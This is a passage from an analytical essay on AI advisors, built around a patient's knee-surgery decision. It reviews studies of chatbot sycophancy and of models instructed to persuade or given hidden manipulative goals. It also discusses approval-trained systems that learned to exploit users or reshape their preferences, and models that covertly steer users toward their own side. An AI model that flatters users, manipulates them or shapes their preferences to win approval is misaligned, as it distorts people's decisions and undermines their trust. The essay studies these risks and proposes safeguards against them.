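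Findings also differ on how much people like agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more supportive chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. That study compared an agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one, and there may be a limit to how much agreement people enjoy. People may also want different things from the two kinds of conversation, since someone choosing a savings plan mostly wants to get it right, while someone describing a quarrel with her sister may want sympathy.

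Conlon and Schwardmann say that agreement could have stronger effects in politics and personal conflict than in the decisions they studied. Joan's decision resembles both kinds, because it involves the odds of stiffness, which are a factual matter, and her dread of more pain, which is not.

### Do people act on what an AI advises?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 people in the UK by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice.

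But 59.5% of the people who had chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The difference of 16 percentage points better indicates how much it mattered that the advice was personal. The rest of the reported advice-following may reflect how easy many suggestions are to follow, or people's wish to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The chatbot may also have advised some participants to do what they already planned to do.

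People reported following advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't become more careful when more is at stake. That concern is reasonable, although the trial didn't assign people to high or low stakes.

The advice did not make people feel better for long. People who discussed a problem felt worse immediately afterwards than those who discussed a hobby, and a few weeks later the two groups felt the same. People who said they had followed the advice did report better well-being, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. A filter removed potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them, and these were only 0.09% of all messages, so dangerous advice doesn't seem to explain the lack of a lasting benefit.

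Flattery doesn't fully explain why people followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no link between how sycophantic a conversation was overall and whether the person followed the advice, although a later breakdown by type of sycophancy did link flattery to following it. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which we wouldn't expect if they acted only on what they already wanted to hear.

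Maier and colleagues measured a choice with real money instead of asking people what they had done. Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. Yet people who talked to the AI gave an average of £25.80 out of a possible £97, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a human and £30.40 for those who got no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, but with about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a shift of a few pounds.

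The AI usually affirmed what people were planning, so this result doesn't show that people resist AI advice. The amount they had in mind beforehand strongly predicted what they finally gave.

A change in behaviour is therefore a poor measure of the harm from catering to users. If a chatbot tells Joan to go ahead with the operation she already wants, a researcher who compares her decision before and after the chat will record no effect. Yet Joan has been harmed, because she never got the advice that might have made her reconsider.

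### Do reasons and personal details make AI advice more persuasive?

People may not check the reasons behind a recommendation very closely. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people advice about everyday conflicts between helping oneself and helping others. In one experiment, an AI's recommendation came with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons, while absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

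In another of their experiments, an AI that had just given irrelevant, inappropriate advice was as persuasive on the next question as one that had performed well. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and accept it if it seems good enough. The dilemmas were imaginary, so participants had little reason to examine the advice carefully. Joan would presumably examine a recommendation about her own knee more carefully, but she still couldn't check some parts of it.

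Personal details might matter more than reasons. A chatbot needs details about Joan's gardening to advise her well, but the more details it has about her, the better it could also predict what will please her. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving GPT-4o people's personal details raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Those details came from a few questionnaires, and an assistant that stores months of a user's conversations would have far more.

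In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation over a longer period. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey the person had filled in, and a third had no personal information.

How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed over the five days mostly because they kept using it. Personalisation contributed much less to these changes, but it did affect how receptive people were to advice and what they disclosed about themselves. Those effects depended on the kind of personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect moderate effects and recruited fewer people than planned, so they could have missed small ones. They didn't test whether a personalised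 chatbot was more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear.

### What happens when researchers tell a chatbot to persuade

In the persuasion experiments, researchers choose what the chatbot should persuade people to think or do, then measure how much it sways them. Some of the effects are large.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two companies offering the same index fund with different fees. One company charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage at the end. For any given monthly investment, one company is better, though people might think the choice is a matter of taste.

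For example (with invented numbers), suppose company A charges £1 per purchase and keeps 10% of the final sum, while company B charges £5 and keeps 2%. If the market stays flat, a £20 investment leaves the user with (20 − 1) × 0.90 = £17.10 from A and (20 − 5) × 0.98 = £14.70 from B. Market changes multiply both amounts equally, so A is always better for a £20 purchase, while B is always better for purchases above £50.

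A random draw determined which company the chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, would promote. The share of people choosing correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher than with no advice when the chatbot promoted the better company, and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Human advisors who earned a commission for the same task also influenced people, but less. Those who said they worked in finance had more influence than human advisors overall, but still less than the chatbot.

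Greubel and colleagues found that participants were just as easily led when they learned that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. In the earlier experiment with a jar of coins, people who knew about an advisor's conflict of interest did discount the advice somewhat.

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to discuss public policy, finance or health with the company's model Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a hidden goal of bringing each person to a particular view. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it no such instruction and told it not to invent facts or deceive. A control group read information cards slanted the same way.

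The researchers measured people's beliefs before and after they talked with the model, then asked them to make commitments based on their final view, including one involving money. They conclude that the model can change beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries. The model was not reliably more successful when it used manipulative techniques more often. Michie and colleagues found something similar in genetic counselling, where the number of directive remarks in a session did not predict whether the client felt steered. In both cases, counting suspicious phrases in a transcript would be a poor way to find the conversations that influenced people most.

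A much smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), followed 53 people in Hong Kong for two weeks. They rated how immoral certain acts were and discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. People who had judged acts harshly became more lenient. Their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and then to 6.8 two weeks later. The 26 people who had judged some acts mildly became stricter about them. Participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than a neutral one, and Teng and colleagues take this to mean that participants didn't notice the influence.

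But the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. Ratings in the neutral condition began near the middle, so they were a poor check on how much of the shift came from this tendency. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this explanation. The study had so few participants that the result still needs to be replicated.

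### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies by what they asked of the AI and what they measured.

| Study | Instructions to the AI | Subject | Outcome | Mainly relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 11 models | None | Personal advice, disputes, misconduct | Endorsement in answers | Catering |
| Cheng and colleagues, experiments | Endorse or criticise | Personal disputes | Judgments and intentions | Effects of catering |
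| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agree, stay neutral or challenge | Personal problems | Feelings and intentions | Effects of catering |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Imitate an ordinary chatbot, or be more supportive | Mostly economic decisions | Choices, mostly with money at stake | Catering and its effects |
| Sharma and colleagues | None from the researchers | Ordinary use | Ratings of transcripts | Catering and directive advice |
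| Luettgau and colleagues | Give advice | Personal problems | Reported behaviour | Following advice |
| Maier and colleagues | Discuss the donation | Giving to charity | Choice with real money | Catering and following advice |
| Landes and colleagues | Recommend, with or without reasons | Moral dilemmas | Judgments | Following advice |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Advise, with or without personal details | Relationships | Attitudes and disclosure | Following advice |
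| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Pursue a hidden goal | Policy, finance, health | Beliefs and commitments | Techniques for shaping approval |
| Greubel and colleagues | Promote one company | Investment fees | Choice with real money | Techniques for shaping approval |
| Teng and colleagues | Change moral ratings | Immoral acts | Judgments | Techniques for shaping approval |

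Self-reports probably exaggerate how often people follow AI advice, which would fit the contrast between Luettgau and colleagues' 75.6% and the unchanged donations. But advice can still influence people's choices when real money is involved. Greubel and colleagues also paid participants according to their choices, and their chatbot changed those choices a great deal.

The kind of question seems to matter more. The investors faced a hard calculation and had little reason to favour either company, so a confident argument could sway them, whereas the donors already had a view about their own money. A chatbot also has more chance to help with factual questions, and the clearest benefit in any of these studies was on questions with a right answer.

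An advisor's instructions also matter. ChatGPT-5.5 was free to go along with each donor, while the investment chatbot was instructed to promote a company. The two experiments differ in both the question and the instructions, so they can't show how much each contributed to the results.

The persuasion experiments also don't quite test shaping approval. The researchers chose what the chatbots would recommend, so the chatbots were giving directive advice, and approval played no part in the choice. But the experiments do show that wording and emphasis, which are also the means of shaping approval, can sway real people considerably, sometimes toward the worse option. Even the milder condition in the Google DeepMind research gave the model a hidden goal, so it can't show whether the model would try to win people over without one.

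There is good evidence that ordinary chatbots slant their answers toward what users already think, but no comparable evidence that they try to win approval for their own recommendations. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to talk users out of bookings without being told to, but its users were simulated. El and Zou came closest to connecting the two findings, because the sales pitches their model learned from simulated customers also worked on real people. Nobody appears to have done the same with advice about health, money or family.

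## Where does the comparison with human professionals break down?

Professional bodies and legislatures wrote their rules for one person advising another, usually face to face and for less than an hour. An AI advisor can do much of the same work, but some of its differences from a person make those rules too lenient or inapplicable, while others make them easier to enforce.

### Foresight

A surgeon who tells Joan that 90% of patients survive the operation influences her, but perhaps only because one figure had to come first. The surgeon doesn't know how Joan would have reacted to hearing that 10% die, so can say that the effect of the wording was accidental. Now suppose an AI advisor predicts a 70% chance that Joan will choose surgery if the survival figure comes first, and a 55% chance if the death figure does (these numbers are invented). Whichever figure it puts first, it in effect selects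 one of those chances. Because the advisor can predict how Joan will react to each wording, the effect can't be called accidental, and there seems to be no default wording it could use without being responsible for that effect.

Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in the SEC's 2023 *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that his mother used to dress him in green and his identical twin in red, so he might now react less well to a green prompt. He asked whether an investment app that avoided showing him green would be doing so to help him make better decisions or to increase the firm's revenue. The app has to use some colour, and once it has data on his reactions, it can't choose one without information about how he is likely to respond.

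The argument is right that the advisor can't call an effect it predicted an accident, but predicting an effect is different from choosing the wording because of it. A dentist knows that an injection will hurt but doesn't give it in order to cause pain. One test is whether the advisor would have used the same wording if it had predicted the opposite effect. If it always puts the survival figure first, and would do so even if that made Joan less likely to accept, then its prediction of her reaction hasn't determined the wording, and it isn't steering her.

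An advisor can also follow a practice that doesn't depend on the prediction, such as giving both figures in random order. In the example, about 62% of people in Joan's position would then choose surgery. The order would still influence each of them, but nobody would have picked it for that effect. The problem remains in part because somebody has to choose the practice. A developer who knows that a fixed order leads to more operations is in the same position as the advisor was, but can at least publish the choice and defend it.

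Whether a trained model can have information and leave it unused is an empirical question, and instructing it to do so may not be enough. In one condition of the experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the chatbot was given details about the user and told to use them to understand the user's stance but "maintain neutrality". This is the right aim, but giving a model the instruction doesn't show that it can follow it.

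Better evidence comes from *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 220 contested questions. The researchers first forced each model to pick a side, then asked it in fresh conversations to argue for a given side or to help a user who was leaning one way. When asked to argue, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of the side they had picked. Yet in the three models whose internal workings the researchers could examine, a simple classifier could identify the model's own side from those internals. For one model on public policy, the classifier was right 88% of the time, compared with 53% for a baseline. So a model can carry information that has no visible effect on its answer.

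But the same information did affect the models' advice. When the researchers altered the internal signal that carried it, the advice reversed in two of the three models. The experiment also concerned a model's own side, whereas training on approval rewards a model for using a forecast of the user's approval. Such training may also have given the model habits of wording that pleased raters in general. The model would then use that wording with Joan without predicting anything about her, so ignoring forecasts during the conversation would not remove the habits.

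An advisor should sometimes use its predictions. If it expects Joan to hear "a small risk" as "no risk", it should choose clearer words. If it expects the risk of stiffness to change her mind, that is a reason to mention the risk, as the *Montgomery* judgment implies. The gap between 70% and 55% is also useful, because it shows that Joan's choice depends on the wording and that she should see both figures. An advisor can also foresee that a good reason will persuade her without manipulating her.

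Foresight therefore makes balance rules stricter, to the extent that the predictions are accurate. Their accuracy depends partly on what the system knows about the user. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out the few users it could exploit when it had background notes about them, but it made more mistakes when it had only the conversation. Lawyers are allowed to word their advice as acceptably as honesty permits. This is fairly safe when a lawyer has only a rough idea of what a client will accept, but foresight makes it more dangerous, because an AI advisor could try hundreds of honest wordings and pick the one most likely to win agreement.

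### Scale

A counsellor's bias reaches only that counsellor's clients. If, to use invented numbers, 10,000 counsellors see 100 clients each, and each counsellor shifts clients' choices by 5 percentage points toward or away from a genetic test at random, the shifts mostly cancel out. The typical net change is about 500 people in a million. If one model advises the same million people and shifts their choices by 5 points toward the test, the net change is 50,000. The difference wouldn't be visible in any one client, because each client's choice shifts by the same amount in both cases.

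MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that modest effects can add up to an enormous one over hundreds of millions of interactions. Elections are an obvious case. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people discussed politics with several language models. The models had instructions to include their "own subjective thoughts" but not to persuade anyone. People of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. These were stated intentions, not votes, but the largest shift exceeded the winning margin in that year's popular vote.

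Professionals' biases don't cancel out as neatly as in the example, because counsellors learn from the same teachers and share a culture. East German counsellors leaned one way as a group, and West German ones leaned less. The difference between professionals and a widely used model is therefore one of degree, but it is large. A doctor who mentions "very good experiences" with one treatment commits a small fault that a regulator can reasonably ignore. If a widely used model has the same habit, the rule requiring balance has to be strict enough to cover it.

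### Motive

Rules about conflicts of interest work best when people can identify the interest. A broker earns a commission, so a regulator can limit it and a client can ask about it. A model earns nothing from a user's choice, but its training may still have given it a tendency to favour one option, and its developer may not know about it.

Pradhan and colleagues measured such tendencies with two numbers. AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for the side the model had picked. If the reply to a user who shares the model's side scores +4, and the reply to a user who leans the other way scores −2, the average of the two (+1) measures how far the model's own side influences its replies. Half the difference between them (3) measures how far the replies follow the user. A model that always told users what they wanted to hear would score 0 and 4, while one that pushed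 its own side on everybody would score 4 and 0.

On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen and Ministral mostly followed the user's view, while Grok 4.6 moved toward its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%. A client couldn't tell from their unforced replies which of them had a view to disclose.

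Across all the subjects, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side and 16% of the time when the user leaned with it. An advisor that challenged everyone to help them think would not show that gap. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never stated a view as its own. This is hidden directive advice rather than catering, though the same models may do both. A forced choice can also make a model look more opinionated than it is, as Sonnet's 4% suggests, so the scores are better evidence of how models treat users than of what models believe.

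Disclosure does little here. A developer can't disclose a tendency it hasn't found, and Joan couldn't work out from a notice that the model "may have views" how much to discount its advice. Human advisers have unconscious motives too, as the US Supreme Court recognised in 1963. But the developer does know about the reward that shaped the model, which is the AI counterpart to a broker's commission. Limits on incentives, such as the ban on sales contests for brokers, therefore carry over to AI better than disclosure does. They won't prevent every problem, since OpenAI knew it had added thumbs-up ratings to the reward and still didn't foresee how the new model would behave.

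### Accountability

Nadine Montgomery could sue over what her obstetrician didn't tell her. Patients can also complain to the General Medical Council, and the doctor may lose the right to practise. A chatbot has no licence to lose. According to a complaint that the Consumer Federation of America and other groups sent to US regulators, therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio gave out invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. Regulators can act against the company behind a chatbot or the professional who uses it, but two American attempts show how difficult that is.

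The first was a set of rules that the SEC proposed for brokers and investment advisers in *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023). If a firm used predictive technology with investors in a way that put its own interests first, it would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effects, and disclosing it would not have been enough. The SEC thought disclosure "may be ineffective" because the systems are complex and learn each investor's preferences, so an accurate notice would be long, technical and always changing. The proposal also applied to conflicts that a firm had not intended, such as an algorithm drifting toward more profitable products, and to prompts and design features that fall short of a recommendation, which Regulation Best Interest doesn't cover.

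The proposal might have covered some catering, since an app that flatters investors to keep them serves the firm's interests. But the SEC withdrew it as of 17 June 2025, along with other proposals. The withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says that any future action would start with a new proposal. A broker that recommends a fund through a chatbot still has the duties that predate the proposal. But the withdrawal leaves a gap for influence that stops short of a recommendation, and steering often takes that form.

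Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, keeps a person responsible for therapy by forbidding anyone to offer it to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, records and similar work, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make treatment decisions, or "detect emotions or mental states". The state's professional licensing department can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation (IDFPR, 2025).

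The ban on detecting emotions comes closest to a legal limit on predicting approval, because an advisor that can't read a client's mood will find it harder to tell what will please her. The ban would also stop a therapist's software from flagging a client in despair. The Act doesn't mention agreement, flattery or balance. It deals with steering only by keeping AI out of the conversation, so it offers no guidance to states that want to allow AI to take part.

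The Act may not cover general chatbots. It exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and the Daily Herald reported that it was unclear whether a company could comply by adding a disclaimer. The department will also rely on complaints to enforce the Act, and a user whose chatbot agrees with everything she says has little reason to complain, just as a client has little reason to complain when her lawyer overrates her case.

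*State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by the maker of a mental health app, reports that the Illinois law was still in force in late October 2026 and found no federal equivalent. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, though Moen describes Tennessee's law as forbidding only the advertising of an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. In California, by contrast, the governor vetoed a bill that would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but allowed only a professional to interpret the result, according to *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

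Complaints and licences are much less effective against an AI advisor than against a person. But correction can be quicker, because a developer that fixes a model fixes it for everyone who uses that version, while a regulator that disciplines one counsellor doesn't change how the others behave.

### Relationship

A patient might see her surgeon twice, but she could talk to a chatbot every evening for a year, and it might remember every conversation. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) identify three features that make people feel they are in a relationship: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither could easily be replaced, and past exchanges shape later ones. They expect memory and personalisation to strengthen all three.

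This is a problem for non-directiveness, which tells the advisor to support the person's *own* decision. Kirk and colleagues point out that people's preferences can form partly through their conversations with an AI system. If a chatbot has spent months sympathising with Joan about her pain, she may come to mind pain more than stiffness. The chatbot could then follow her values perfectly and still be acting on preferences it helped create. A counsellor who meets a client twice has much less opportunity to shape the client's preferences, so the norm needs to be stricter for an advisor that is always available.

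Constant availability also undermines safeguards that depend on a pause. German law requires three days between pregnancy-conflict counselling and an abortion, and people who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest resist its influence better if they can decide later and in private. Neither safeguard helps much if an AI advisor is on the person's phone throughout. Users may also not notice the influence. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research where users mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary assistance, and other research where emotional appeals kept people talking to AI companions for longer after they said goodbye.

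A chatbot that works only in text can't see what a stranger in the waiting room could, such as Joan wincing as she stands up or her husband answering every question for her. It has only her account, which she may slant toward the answer she wants. Unless it asks many questions, it will have trouble following a rule that requires advisors to consider a client's circumstances. But it also has no face or tone of voice to give away an opinion, whereas the German and Swiss geneticists said their faces and voices gave away their opinions.

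### Where AI has the advantage

Nobody can find out what a surgeon would have said if Joan had leaned the other way, because the surgeon has already met her. With a chatbot, a researcher can reverse her leaning and ask again, as Conlon and Schwardmann did. Pradhan and colleagues also repeated each version three times, because a model's answers vary by chance. The SEC similarly suggested that firms compare versions of a system to measure the effect of a conflict of interest. Such comparisons take little effort and make a candour rule easier to enforce for AI than for lawyers.

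A chatbot's scale can make a small bias harmful, but it also makes the bias possible to find. If about half of people choose surgery, a researcher needs roughly 10,000 conversations in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a two-percentage-point shift in their choices. A counsellor with 300 clients a year would take more than sixty years to see that many people, but a popular chatbot may do it in a day.

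In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, an AI judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies on public policy when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The judge could evidently distinguish the two conditions, but automated review of transcripts is less reliable than that suggests. More cues didn't reliably mean more influence, and conversations with simulated users contained more cues than conversations with real people. Review also requires a person or a machine to read what users wrote in confidence.

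An AI advisor's time costs very little, so it doesn't need to shorten a consultation as a hurried doctor does by prescribing an antibiotic. It can go through every alternative with the user, and do so again the next day. The complaint in *Montgomery* that consultations are too short therefore doesn't excuse an AI advisor, and its duties to explain can be more demanding, although excessively long explanations don't help users.

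Second opinions from AI advisors are easy to get, but they may not be independent. If a user told GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen and Ministral which way she leaned on a public policy question, all three would probably agree with her. She would learn more by asking without revealing her leaning. Even then, the models might share a bias, as those in the voting experiment apparently did.

### Does the fear of eugenics have a counterpart?

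Genetic counsellors adopted non-directiveness partly to show that they weren't using advice to individuals to carry out a programme for the population. A similar worry arises now that one company's model advises a large part of a population. The comparison is unfair in some respects, because eugenicists had legal backing and forced sterilisation on people, while a company's users can leave and the company may have no goal for the population.

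AI advice more closely resembles what happened inside the clinics. In the 19-country survey, geneticists who wanted to help individuals decide often also wanted fewer carriers, and each patient could seem to choose freely while decisions overall shifted in one direction. If a widely used model made prenatal testing sound slightly more sensible than declining it, fewer children might be born with the conditions tested for, even though nobody had ordered that result or perhaps even wanted it. There is no evidence that any model does this, but someone reviewing one conversation at a time would not notice if it did.

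MacAskill and Davidson expect a political backlash if an AI system carries, or seems to carry, the values of one company. They consider the objection that competition will prevent this by forcing companies to give users what they want. They think competition still leaves companies a good deal of freedom, partly because only a few will lead the field. They also accept that competition may favour sycophantic systems. A company that removes its own values from the advice to please customers may end up with an AI that recommends whatever those customers will approve of.

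The historical reason for non-directiveness therefore applies to AI advisors too, but only on questions of value. A company shouldn't decide how much Joan should mind stiffness, or whether a couple should have a disabled child, but it has good reason to tell Joan how often stiffness happens, even if she doesn't want to hear it. *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a way to keep a company's values out of political answers, in which users openly choose a perspective for the model to adopt, as "a tool you pick up, not a filter you can’t see". Users would then know which values shaped the answer, though many would presumably pick the perspective they already hold. If Joan could choose a perspective for medical advice, her choice might change how the advisor weighed pain against kneeling, but it shouldn't change the odds the advisor gives her.

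## What rule against steering could an AI advisor follow?

In the invented example of three treatments, A is best for the user, B is what she approves of most readily when the advisor describes the treatments plainly, and C is worst for her but wins the most approval when the advisor describes it persuasively. A good rule should lead an advisor to recommend A.

To compare rules, we have to guess how the user responds to advice. Suppose she follows a recommendation if she approves of it. Otherwise she chooses between the other two treatments, with probabilities proportional to how readily she would approve of each in plain wording. If she gets no recommendation, she chooses among all three the same way. Her choices then have these average values to her:

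| What the advisor does | Average value to the user (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Recommends A in the most effective wording | 62.8 |
| Recommends A in plain wording | 59.8 |
| Recommends nothing | 55.9 |
| Recommends B in plain wording | 55.5 |
| Recommends C in the most effective wording | 42.1 |

### Rules about when to recommend

The simplest rule is never to recommend anything. This stops the advisor from telling the user to take B or C, but she still picks B most often (44% of the time) because she already leaned toward it. She ends up at 55.9, almost the same as the 55.5 she would reach with a catering advisor, because both advisors leave her leanings unchanged. The rule also covers only the recommendation, so an advisor can still steer her by describing all three treatments and leaving C's drawbacks until the end, without ever saying which one it favours.

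A milder rule is to recommend only when asked, which protects people who want only facts. But the rule limits only when the advisor can make a recommendation, so once the user asks, it could still recommend A, B or C. The rule therefore changes nothing for the many people who start by asking a chatbot what they should do. It also fails people who don't know there is anything to ask.

### Rules about how to influence

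Another rule would allow the advisor to use only influence it would be willing to disclose. To win approval for C, the advisor would have to be willing to tell the user, "I left the drawbacks until last because you are more likely to agree that way." Hearing this would probably make her stop agreeing. The advisor's reason for recommending B, that she will like it, is also awkward to disclose. Read strictly, the rule leads the advisor to recommend A, and it prevents most influence that works only while the user doesn't notice it.

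The rule fails when the advisor doesn't recognize its own steering. A model may have learned in training to play down drawbacks, and the reasons it gives may have little to do with that habit. The rule also depends on what the advisor would disclose, and some steering sounds kind when disclosed. A user may be completely satisfied to hear "I'm starting with the survival figure because it is less frightening." An advisor that can predict which recommendations she will approve can presumably also predict which disclosures she will accept.

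The advisor could instead choose its wording without regard to the predicted effect on approval. This removes the advantage that clever wording gives C. But an advisor that still wants approval will then recommend B, so the rule prevents it from shaping approval but not from catering. This is still a large improvement, since the user does about 13 points better with B than with C. The rule leads to A only if something else, such as a duty of candour, determines the recommendation.

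The rule makes honest advisors less helpful. The most effective wording also increases approval of A, and the user gains three points on average when the advisor uses it. Some of that gain may come from a clearer explanation, which the rule should not forbid. A sensible version therefore lets the advisor choose words because the user will understand them better, even if she also approves more, as long as it would have used the same words if it had predicted the opposite reaction.

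### Asking about aims first

None of these rules gives the advisor a way to determine that A is best. A better candidate is to find out what the user wants to achieve, then judge the options against it. Suppose the user wants to keep her movement and get quick relief from pain. The treatments score as follows on each goal, and their overall value depends on how much weight she gives to movement.

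| Treatment | Movement | Quick relief | Value if movement counts for 60% | Value if 30% | Value if 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| C | 10 | 85 | 40 | 62.5 | 77.5 |

Her actual weight on movement is 60%, so the rule yields A even though she is leaning toward B. The rule prevents ordinary catering because the advisor goes by what she wants from a treatment, not which treatment she would like to hear about. It also lets her check the recommendation against what she said. If she had put little weight on movement, C would have been honest advice.

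But asking people what they want can change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in psychology and economics on how people form preferences. People often put a preference together when asked for it, and they may express different ones depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The paper concludes that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation".

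An advisor that wanted approval for C could therefore begin by asking how badly the user slept last night, and never ask what she would miss if she could no longer kneel. If her answers then give movement a weight of 30% instead of 60%, C becomes the best treatment by her own stated aims, so nothing in the recommendation would look wrong. The advisor can reduce this risk by asking about everything the options affect, reading the answers back, and letting her correct them before it names a treatment. This is worth the trouble for surgery but not for choosing a restaurant, and it won't help someone who has no settled aims.

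### What the user would endorse later

The most attractive candidate is to recommend what the user would endorse after living with the result. If C's drawbacks appear after a year, she will probably regret choosing C by then and wish she had chosen A. As long as what she cares about stays the same, this rule leads the advisor to recommend A and prevents it from catering to a passing wish or winning her over with a selective description.

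But the choice itself can change what Joan cares about. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that after people choose, they value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially when their first preferences were weak or uncertain. Many people who ask for advice have such preferences. If Joan has the operation and ends up with a stiff knee, she may give up gardening, take up birdwatching, and say sincerely that she chose well. Her adjustment is good for her, but it is weak evidence that the advice was good.

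An advisor can also win a user's endorsement by changing what she wants. Micah Carroll, who helped train a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up, analysed this problem with other colleagues in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In the usual mathematical model of training, a system's actions change the world while the goal stays fixed. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the actions can also change the person's preferences, so an outcome can be bad by her earlier preferences and good by her later ones. They show that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people's preferences, including in ways those people may not want.

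The table of weights shows how this could happen. If the advisor leaves the user's aims alone and recommends A, the user will later rate the result 70. If it spends months dwelling on her pain until movement has a weight of only 10%, she will rate C 77.5, although C is still worth 40 by her original aims. An advisor that maximises later endorsement would therefore change her aims and recommend C.

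The problem can arise even when the advisor recommends the right treatment. If the advisor could persuade her that only movement matters, she would rate A at 90. No treatment does well on both of her aims, so she would be easier to satisfy if she cared about only one. An advisor scored on her later endorsement therefore has an incentive to simplify what she cares about.

Judging recommendations by the user's original preferences would remove the advisor's incentive to steer her, but it would tie her to views she may have formed in ignorance. Someone who has just received a diagnosis may reasonably come to care about different things, and an assistant she uses for ten years shouldn't keep acting on the preferences she had at the start. Recommendations could instead be judged by the preferences she would have developed without the advisor, but nobody can observe those, and they would exclude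 changes that came from good advice as well as changes that came from steering.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards of this kind and find that each either risks causing unwanted influence or is too risk-averse. They also find that limiting how far ahead a system plans may help somewhat, because gradually changing a person's values brings gains only over time. But an advisor that plans less far ahead has more incentive to seek immediate approval.

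The best reply is that an advisor can choose a recommendation by the aims the user has described, instead of trying to maximise her later endorsement. It would use predicted endorsement only as a veto, dropping the recommendation if she would probably reject it once she knew both how it turned out and how the advisor had presented it. The advisor would then gain nothing by making her easier to please.

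This reply is fairly convincing for a single decision. It is weaker for an advisor that talks to the user every day, because the aims she describes next year may already reflect this year's conversations. Kanwal and Tran would require changes in preferences to be coherent, grounded in knowledge, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. Judging how preferences change is better than judging the final opinion, but the last condition still relies on the reflection of a person who has already changed.

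Separating the user's beliefs from her aims also helps. If an advisor tells her how often C leads to stiffness, she may choose a different option while still giving movement a weight of 60%. Most useful advice changes beliefs in this way, and an advisor can give it freely if the facts are right. The advisor should be much more cautious about changing her weights, and should do so openly, perhaps by asking her to imagine a year without kneeling and then a year with the pain.

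The more successful candidate rules can be combined. An advisor could ask about the user's aims in neutral terms, recommend the option that best serves those aims regardless of the reaction it predicts, word its advice to help her understand it, and reconsider if she would object on learning how it had influenced her.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

Some of the rules that developers have published come close to this combination. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

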